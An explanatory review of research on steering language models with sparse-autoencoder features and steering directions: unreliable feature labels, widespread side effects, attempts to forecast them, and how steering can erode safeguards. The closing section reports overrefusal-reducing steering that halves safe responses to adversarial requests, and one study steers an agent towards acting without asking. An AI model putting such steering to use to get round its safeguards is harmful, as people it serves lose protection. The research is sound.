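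The experiment used simple sentences, two small models and four concepts with clear-cut values. It shows that features that appear to represent only one concept when probed can have broad effects when steered, but it is too limited to show how common this is among the millions of features in a large model.

### What a label describes

People name an SAE feature from the passages that activate it, but this doesn't measure how later layers respond to its decoder direction. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) make the same point about labels written by language models in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. When they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open SAEs for Llama 3.1, steering worked in some cases but was sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

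Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. A feature can meet both conditions and still be pleiotropic, because neither condition rules out changes to other concepts.

Some features fail the second condition. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which mainly track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 in all. For each feature they first used a method called the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it would favour if it acted on the output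 directly. They then calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are also among those 20.
- The output score measures how much one of those 20 tokens rises in probability and rank when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

Two of their examples differ sharply:

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
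|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after "She saw a", medium or best dose | a teacher responsible for teaching her son | a girl in the crowd with messy hair |
| Text at a high dose | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The "primary" feature had no useful steering effect at any dose. At a high dose, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature produced fluent text about hair, although the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair.

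Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. A feature chosen because its label fits is therefore likely to do little when steered, especially if it comes from an early layer.

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. On the AXBENCH benchmark, where Wu and colleagues had found that SAEs lost to simple baselines, the steering score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs, not with their own unfiltered features. Asking for the concept in the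 prompt scored 1.07 at both layers.

Other ways of choosing features from their activations have the same weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines the common practice of steering with the few features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, these features were not the best set. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which fits the finding that SAEs split one concept across many features.

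The output score can't explain the low selectivity in the four-concept experiment. Mueller and colleagues knew that a feature's activations can correlate with a concept without the feature having much effect on the output, and they chose features by their estimated effect on the final layer. Those features did change their target concepts. A feature with a high output score promotes the expected tokens, but it can also change many other things.

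### The same feature at different doses

People often check a feature's label by steering with it at one typical dose. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this test is too narrow. They varied the dose, steered with several features together, and compared the results with steering in random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on passages in which the model denied having thoughts or feelings. The model was steered with this feature while answering questions such as "Are you sentient?", and it gave 96 answers at each dose. For scale, the residual stream vector at that layer had an average length of about 1,577.

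| Dose | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply controlled them. At dose 500 the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. But the text was also deteriorating. Only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeating phrases and kept a varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text, which looks for loops and very short answers, flagged none of the answers.

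A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At dose −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was about as varied as in unsteered text. The label described what the feature accompanied in normal text, but did not indicate that steering would produce the "we" voice.

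It isn't clear how often this happens. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other convincing case. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that Qwen's text had already become repetitive at the doses that changed its style, so the search had little chance of finding one.

When they steered features jointly, they found a side effect that tests of single features had missed. The three nearly perpendicular Qwen features they used had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at dose −500 left unrelated tasks, such as recipes, intact. When they suppressed all three, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout, but meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" appeared where quantities and instructions belonged. The strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 after steering in random directions that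 distorted the residual stream by a similar amount, and none of 360 after suppressing five other sets of three features.

None of the three labels suggests a connection to recipes. The pattern resembles two genes that can each compensate for the other, so damage appears only when both fail.

The result also seems to conflict with the near-perfect addition that Mueller and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that suppressing three features at once is a larger intervention than suppressing one. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy feature alone with a similar total distortion, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes, too few to separate the two conditions clearly. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature at matched strength did about as much damage as suppressing three. The outcomes also differ in kind, because a probe's log odds can rise smoothly, whereas a recipe may stay intact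 until several small changes together make the wrong token the most likely one.

### The same feature in different contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect varies with the surrounding text. They removed one active feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token. Each removal gives a vector with one entry per token. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per feature to get a set of vectors for each one.

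If a feature had the same effect everywhere, all the vectors would point the same way. The researchers tested this by measuring the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 when they all share a direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the vectors did not share a direction, the researchers tested for looser structure, such as variation along only a few dimensions.

The study covers two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry stable facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. The table pools the results from three types of SAE and leaves out features with too few usable contexts.

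| Effect of removing the feature | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Some other structure | 2,058 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Diffuse or impossible to classify | 8,549 (80%) | 233 (97%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

The model relied on the pointer-like features. In one task, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model must give the right label when the triggers reappear among distractors. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be necessary for a task without pushing the output in any fixed direction.

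A feature can affect tokens inconsistently without being pleiotropic. A feature that helps the model copy words has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its direction in the logits changes even though copying may be the only behaviour involved. Conversely, a feature with one consistent direction could make every answer both shorter and ruder. The study measures whether a feature's effect is stable, which matters for predicting side effects from a few test prompts, but it doesn't measure how many behaviours the feature affects.

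Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one model, and they removed features instead of adding them, which may not show what milder interventions would do. The large share of unclassifiable cases is another reason for caution, because a case can fail every test for structure and still have some.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Even if labels are unreliable for individual features, SAEs with features that are easier to interpret might still be better for steering overall. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

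To score interpretability, a language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. To score steering, another model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers the score sharply.

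More interpretable SAEs steered somewhat better. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 520 or more active features per token, it was slightly negative, but well within what chance could produce.

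Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The mean steering score for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.13 to 0.33, compared with 0.23 when they selected by output score. The other two models also improved. The gain from selection had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero).

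They interpret this as a wider gap between interpretability and usefulness among the best steering features. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the final score. An SAE that steered badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but the more interpretable SAEs may still steer better after selection.

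The steering score also measures only part of specificity. It drops when a feature ruins fluency or makes the model ignore the instruction, but a feature that also changes tone or political slant could still get the maximum score. Selecting features for their large effect on the next token might favour those with more side effects, although the study did not test this.

### Features that do steer selectively

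Some features come much closer to changing only one concept. In the four-concept experiment, the best selectivity score for each SAE ranged from 0.61 to 2.74, well above the means. A score of 2.74 means that the average side effect across the eight unrelated values is about 5% of the intended effect. Four of the six SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B had at least one feature with a score above 1, which moved its target more than all the unrelated values combined. These are the highest of about eleven scores for each SAE, so some may be partly due to chance, but they show that broad side effects are not inevitable.

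Language-specific features are another example. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B for ones tied to a single language. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language. It also had to be active less than half as often in each of the other 14 languages. Only 540 features passed.

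Andrylie and colleagues steered with all of one language's features at once, across every layer, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language. The effect spread less to other languages than when they suppressed individual neurons chosen in a similar way. Steering the English features, however, had little effect, perhaps because the model and the SAEs learned mostly from English and split it into finer features. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who removed language-specific features at selected layers and likewise found that the damage was largely limited to the target language.

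Amplifying the features did almost the opposite. It barely affected the target language but could severely disrupt the others. A likely reason is that French features are already active in French text, so strengthening them changes little. In German text, strengthening them makes the model give more probability to French words, so it predicts the German text less accurately.

Whether this counts as a side effect depends on the target behaviour. Worse prediction of German is part of the intended change if the aim is to make the model write in French, but it is a serious side effect if the aim is to improve the model's French without affecting its German. In free generation, amplification made the model switch languages more often, although higher doses also produced more incoherent text. When the model wrote code, it could put the comments in the target language and leave the programming syntax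 in English.

The evidence that suppression is selective also covers only effects on the 15 languages the researchers compared. Features that don't change German perplexity might still affect politeness or accuracy. The researchers also steered with sets of features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature is selective.

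## How many other behaviours change, and can this be forecast?

Steering a language model towards one behaviour usually changes twenty or more others, though most of the changes are small. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found 22 to 33 side effects for the average steering direction. Without steering the model, they could forecast whether many behaviours would rise or fall, but they were much worse at forecasting which behaviours would change the most.

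### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Mueller and colleagues measured only four concepts. Ong and colleagues chose a list of behaviours that a chatbot's users might notice, such as using analogies, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and writing tests for code. The behaviours fall into seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They fixed the list in advance and removed nothing from it afterwards.

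The experiment produced a table for each model, called a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured behaviour, and each cell holds the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's behaviour. The diagonal holds the intended effects, and the remaining cells hold possible side effects.

For each row, they used only doses at which the text stayed coherent, including negative doses, which suppress the behaviour. They rejected a dose if it made the text too repetitive or more than 20% less predictable to the unsteered model. They then steered at five doses on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets, and sampled four answers per prompt at each dose, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model.

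The prompts had to give a behaviour the chance to appear without asking for it. For example, one set consisted of borderline requests that a model might refuse. The team also tested each set in a trial run and rejected it if the target behaviour's response to steering was less than 1.5 times the largest side effect. If this rule biased the results, it probably made steering look more specific than it is.

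Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4 for 64 of them and yes or no for the other three. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so an answer with its probability split evenly between 2 and 3 scored 2.5. This picks up shifts too small to change the most likely rating.

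For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at different doses. If the empathy scores at doses −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3, for example, the slope is 0.13 points per unit of dose, or 0.52 points over the whole range. The value in the cell is the average slope across the prompts.

With 52 working directions and 66 other behaviours for each, a Gemma model has 3,432 possible side effects to test. At the usual 5% significance level, about 170 of them would appear significant by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter cutoff so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the reported effects are false. For Gemma-3-4B, that cutoff was a p-value of about 0.016.

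They also steered in a random direction to check whether the side effects came from disturbing the model in general. Even at 7.5 times the normal dose, this moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. The check covered just six cells, but the shift is so far below the typical side effect that a larger check probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

### How many side effects, and how large

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
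|---|---|---|---|
| Possible side effects tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The sizes are changes over a direction's whole range of doses, so steering only one way, from no dose to the maximum, would typically cause about half as much change.

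Most of these side effects are statistically significant but small. The average steering direction has one or two side effects larger than half a point on Gemma-3-4B, and about seven on the other two models. A few are as large as an intended effect might be. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policies raised initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers cut the use of examples by 0.92 points.

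A larger experiment would detect more small effects, which would raise the count and lower the median. The number of large side effects should be more stable.

The size of a side effect in points doesn't measure how much it matters. In a tutor, half a point less caution about dangerous requests may do more harm than half a point more humour. The judge's scale also isn't calibrated across behaviours, so changes of 0.25 points in empathy and in thoroughness may not be equally noticeable.

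The scores may also be wrong. A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers it scored almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but two language models can share the same mistakes. The first judge agreed much less with one of the researchers, who rated answers for 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's drafts, without seeing the judge's scores. It met the preset standard of agreement on only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies.

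The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings for others, can also produce false side effects in judges' scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 language models that graded essays and found an average leftover correlation of 0.26 between ratings of different traits. On the same essays, though, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters. A strong halo in Ong and colleagues' judge would make its scores move together on unsteered text too, but the strongest shared pattern there accounted for only 9–10% of the variation in scores.

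The count of 22 to 33 side effects is also for steering directions, not single features. A difference of means may blend several features, so the count doesn't estimate how pleiotropic one feature is. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the direction, since all its side effects are real.

### One pattern behind most of the variation

One pattern accounts for 64–65% of the variance in each matrix of side effects, even though there are thousands of pairs of behaviours. We can reconstruct this pattern by giving each steering direction a number for how strongly it drives the pattern and each measured behaviour a number for how strongly it responds. The product of the two numbers is the predicted side effect. For example, a direction with a strength of 2 would change a behaviour with a response of 0.3 by 0.6 points, and one with a response of −0.1 by −0.2 points.

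The pattern runs from elaborate to terse answers. Initiative, examples and building up an explanation from simpler ideas are at the elaborate end, while minimal answers and punchy marketing copy are at the terse end. The more a direction drives the pattern, the more it tends to lengthen answers, with a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 in all three models.

Steering seems to change what the model includes in its answers, and longer answers are one result. A statistical model of vertical pleiotropy, in which steering changes length and length causes all the other side effects, explained only 11–19% of the variance. The pattern also remained when the researchers adjusted the judge's scores for the length of each answer.

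The dominant pattern also explains large side effects better than typical ones. In 43–50% of the significant cells, most of the effect came from something other than that pattern. After the researchers removed differences in how sensitive each behaviour is, the matrices had about five patterns of comparable strength, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions. Five is far fewer than 67, which gives some hope of forecasting, but too many to summarise as "more talkative" or "less talkative".

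### Why side effects need not be mutual

Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, even though steering towards the second reduces the first. Effects had opposite signs like this in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, including thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty on Gemma-3-4B.

There were 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen2.5-7B. These are unlikely to be noise. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, both effects kept their signs in both halves in 95–100% of cases. A stricter test, which required solid evidence of both effects in the same pair, confirmed all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

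A symmetric similarity measure has the same value in both directions, so it must get one of the signs wrong in each of these pairs. If steering towards A raises B by 0.3 and steering towards B lowers A by 0.2, the best single forecast is the average, 0.05. That forecast is off by 0.25 in each direction and leaves 96% of the total squared effect unexplained.

The same calculation works for pairs whose effects differ only in size. Over the whole matrix, 35–41% of the total squared effect could not be reproduced by any symmetric measure. Some of this is measurement error, and Ong and colleagues base their argument on the opposite signs instead.

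### Cosine similarity as a forecast

People often use the cosine similarity between two steering directions to guess whether steering one behaviour will affect the other, because it takes almost no computation. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained 6% of the variance in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B.

A variant called whitening raised the share of variance explained to 21% and 23% on the Gemma models. Steering directions tend to point in similar directions because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and whitening corrects for this.

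Asymmetry alone can't explain such poor results, since most mutually significant pairs have matching signs. Cosine similarity compares two steering directions, but under the local linear account, the effect on B depends on which changes in the model B responds to. Those changes may have little to do with the direction built to produce B.

In a larger model, nearly perpendicular directions also had overlapping effects. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap measured four behaviours directly from the model's actions in 50 scenarios, without an LLM judge: whether it avoided asking the user (autonomy), how many other tools it called (tool use), how many turns it took (persistence) and what share of its calls ran code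 or wrote files (risk). The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations.

| Steered towards | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five directions raised autonomy, though no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap concludes that they all affect one disposition, whether to act or to ask.

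The evidence is stronger for the autonomy, tool-use and deference directions, which made the model act more, than for the persistence and risk directions, which mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. The persistence and risk scores of 1.29 may only mean that the model became less active, because a model that stops using tools altogether never asks the user anything and so also scores as autonomous. Most of the directions came from different layers, which makes their cosine similarities hard to interpret. Only tool use and risk came from the same layer, and their cosine similarity was −0.065.

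*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), however, reports that across six models, a steering direction's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicted its effect on attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Ong and colleagues looked for a similar link with their scores for refusing borderline requests and found none. Both results may be right, since the two studies measured different outcomes.

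### A forecast from unsteered text

The alternative that Ong and colleagues propose treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour by what the steering direction does to the activations, and the measured behaviour by how it shows up in them. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's ordinary answers, without steering. Record the activations at the layer where the steering would take place and at a later layer, and have the judge score each answer. They used between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model, around 1% of what the full matrix needs.
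2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's score from the activations at the later layer.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They used ridge regression, an ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights.
4. For a steering direction v_i, compute Wv_i, the change expected at the later layer. The forecast for behaviour j is ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩, where the brackets stand for the usual dot product.

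Behaviour j should rise if the forecast is positive and fall if it is negative. The forecast's units are arbitrary, so it can rank side effects but not give their sizes in points.

In this invented example, each layer has two numbers, and W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). The steering directions are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (1, 1), and the probes are r_A = (0.5, 0.5) and r_B = (1, −2).

- Steering towards A gives Wv_A = (1, 1). The forecast for B is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, so B should fall.
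- Steering towards B gives Wv_B = (2, 0). The forecast for A is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, so A should rise.

The cosine similarity between v_A and v_B is 0.71, so one would wrongly expect steering towards either behaviour to increase the other. Without W, the product of v_A and r_B is +1, which has the wrong sign because the layers in between change what the direction means.

The method also works for behaviours that nobody knows how to steer, because step 2 only requires recognising them. Comparing two behaviours by cosine similarity requires a working steering direction for each.

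### How well it works

To test the method, the researchers predicted all the side effects of one steering direction at a time, without using any of that direction's measured effects. They then ranked the behaviours from the largest fall to the largest rise and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

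| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
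| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The propagation forecast is the best method that requires no steering, but it is still weak. Given two behaviours, it correctly picks the one that will rise more in 58–62% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For pairs with clearly different side effects, the figure is 70–73%. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to 0.22–0.30, and the probe without W did slightly better than the forecast on Gemma-3-12B.

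Someone who has already measured a matrix for the model would get a better forecast by finding the most similar steering direction and using its side effects as the prediction. The propagation forecast is for people who have not run the 128,000 answers needed to measure that matrix.

The propagation forecast is more useful for predicting the signs of side effects. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have scored 50–58%. Cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top 10%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Cosine similarity predicts the whole ranking of side effects poorly, but when it gives a strong signal, it predicts signs nearly as well as the propagation forecast. Its main disadvantage there is that it can't make predictions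 for behaviours without a working direction.

The propagation forecast's top 10% included only about a fifth of the largest effects, though it got the sign right at least 90% of the time for those it flagged. A developer who used it as a safety check would miss most of the big side effects or have to test many more behaviours.

The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour being measured than on the steering direction. Some behaviours move easily whatever the direction, and this alone explains 34–49% of the variance in size, while the choice of direction alone explains 5–15%. A developer who could check only five behaviours would therefore find more of the largest side effects by picking the five with the highest average sensitivity (two or three) than by picking the forecast's top five (one or two). However, measuring average sensitivity requires earlier steering experiments on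 the same model.

The forecast can also help compare directions. The length of Wv, which estimates how much a direction disturbs the later layer overall, correlated with the direction's total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Some of this correlation reflects dose, because disruptive directions needed lower doses to keep the text coherent. After allowing for dose, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the 0.27 may be due to chance.

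The probes seem to cause most of the errors. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the true change in activations instead of Wv, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better than the forecast's. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlations on new directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The original probes were trained on ordinary text, and steering may produce activations that are rare in such text. The activations apparently contain the information needed for a better forecast, but so far steering experiments have been needed to learn how to extract it.

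### Forecasting the side effects of single features

Duan studied 300 single SAE features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan measured two properties of its effect on Wikipedia passages, some of which activate the feature strongly and some of which don't. The study didn't use target behaviours or a judge.

Stability measures how consistently steering changes the output across passages. For each passage, Duan recorded the change in the logits and calculated its cosine similarity with the average change. Stability is the mean of the absolute values of these similarities. A value of 1 means the changes all lie along one line.

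Collateral is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel of commonly active ones. Duan divides this by the length of the logit change, so that strong features aren't penalised just for having larger effects. If steering changes 12 later features and the logit change has length 4, the collateral per unit of effect is 3. But the length includes unwanted changes as well as wanted ones, so a feature that wrecks the output would get a larger denominator and a better score.

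The predictors are all statistics that researchers can compute without steering:

- the geometry of the SAE, including crowding, which is a decoder direction's average similarity to its nearest neighbours
- how often and how evenly the feature is active
- how many other features tend to be active at the same time
- the direct-logit footprint, meaning the size and spread of the logit change if the decoder direction acted on the output with no layers in between

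A regression on these statistics ranked held-out features fairly well. For stability (this time counting signs), the rank correlations were 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. For the number of later features disturbed, they were 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. How often a feature is active predicted almost nothing on its own.

These correlations are higher than those for the propagation forecast, but the tasks are too different to compare. Duan predicts one overall score for each feature, while Ong and colleagues predict which of dozens of behaviours will change.

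The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, crowding was the best predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the direct-logit footprint, at 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, it was the length of the feature's encoder vector, which correlated with stability at 0.35. A developer with a new model would therefore need to steer a few hundred features to fit the regression before using it to screen the rest.

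### What screening achieved

In each model, Duan then used the regression to choose 25 to 32 features predicted to be clean (high stability, low collateral) and as many predicted to be messy. The regression had not been trained on any of these features. Duan steered both groups on new passages.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
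| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

Screening helped with both measures in GPT-2, but with only one in each of the other models. Collateral fell most clearly in Llama, by about 26%, and the two groups there had effects of nearly equal size. It fell by 13% in GPT-2, but that reduction was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, or when Duan doubled the dose. In Gemma it fell by only 4%.

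Comparing the features with the best and worst predictions also exaggerates the screen's benefit, because a developer without a screen would presumably pick features roughly at random. Duan also included groups of random features. In Gemma, the clean features had almost the same collateral as random ones (0.433 and 0.434), so the screen only helped to avoid bad features. In GPT-2, the clean features were more stable than random ones, but their lower collateral could have been due to chance.

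The benefit also depended on the SAE. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE that had four times as many features. The regression still predicted well, but the reduction in collateral was no longer significant. Steering with a different SAE may therefore require a new screen, even for the same model.

In Gemma and Llama, even the clean features had stabilities of only about 0.2, meaning that the same feature at the same dose changed the output in largely different ways from one passage to the next. Hoang and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they removed features from Gemma-2-2B. A forecast based on a feature's average effect will be of little use for a particular prompt if the effect varies this much.

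The doses were also very small. In the three smaller models, they changed the next-token predictions by at most about as much as changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 56%. It isn't clear that features which are clean at these doses would stay clean at doses that visibly change a model's behaviour.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest dose of each SAE feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, testing 75 to 300 features per experiment. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller doses. The rank correlation between crowding and dose was −0.29 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too.

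The same overlap could give crowded features more side effects, as it seems to in GPT-2. A developer who picks the features that respond to the lowest doses might therefore choose those with the most side effects, although a lower dose causes fewer of them. Comparing crowded and isolated features at doses that change the target behaviour equally would show which effect is larger. But Khan and colleagues measured only refusal, and Duan used the same dose for every feature.

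## Does steering damage general abilities or safety?

Moderate steering usually leaves a model about as fluent and knowledgeable as before, but it can weaken the model's safeguards in ways that general benchmarks don't detect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering typically changed scores on two tests of factual knowledge by less than 5 points, even though it made the models easier to misuse.

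### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds, according to what should stay the same:

- General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- Control specificity concerns behaviours closely related to the target behaviour. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
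- Robustness specificity concerns those related behaviours on altered or adversarial inputs. The model should still refuse harmful requests when someone has written them to get round its safeguards.

"Control" here means a behaviour to hold constant, not a comparison experiment. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, similarly distinguishes the primary behaviours that researchers steer from secondary ones that may shift as side effects.

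Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, usually fluency or exam scores. Two included a test of control specificity, one of them only partial, and none included a test of robustness.

### Fewer needless refusals

Their first task was to reduce overrefusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five methods on four open models:

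- Difference of means works as described earlier.
- The linear probe method steers with the weights of a probe that separates wanted from unwanted answers.
- A supervised steering vector comes from training, which adjusts the vector until adding it makes the wanted answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalisation starts with one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts from the first some of what the two share, then removes the result from the activations.

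For the first four methods, the training examples included refusals of harmful requests so that the directions would preserve this behavior. The researchers also chose each dose to widen the gap between the rates at which the model answered harmless and harmful requests. The table shows percentage scores before and after steering with a difference of means. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

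| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers borderline harmless requests | 84 → 92 | 84 → 94 | 68 → 100 | 63 → 81 |
| MMLU | 55 → 48 | 62 → 59 | 49 → 50 | 29 → 29 |
| Safe on plain harmful requests | 97 → 93 | 88 → 86 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 96 |
| Safe on adversarial requests | 55 → 27 | 60 → 44 | 92 → 77 | 60 → 44 |

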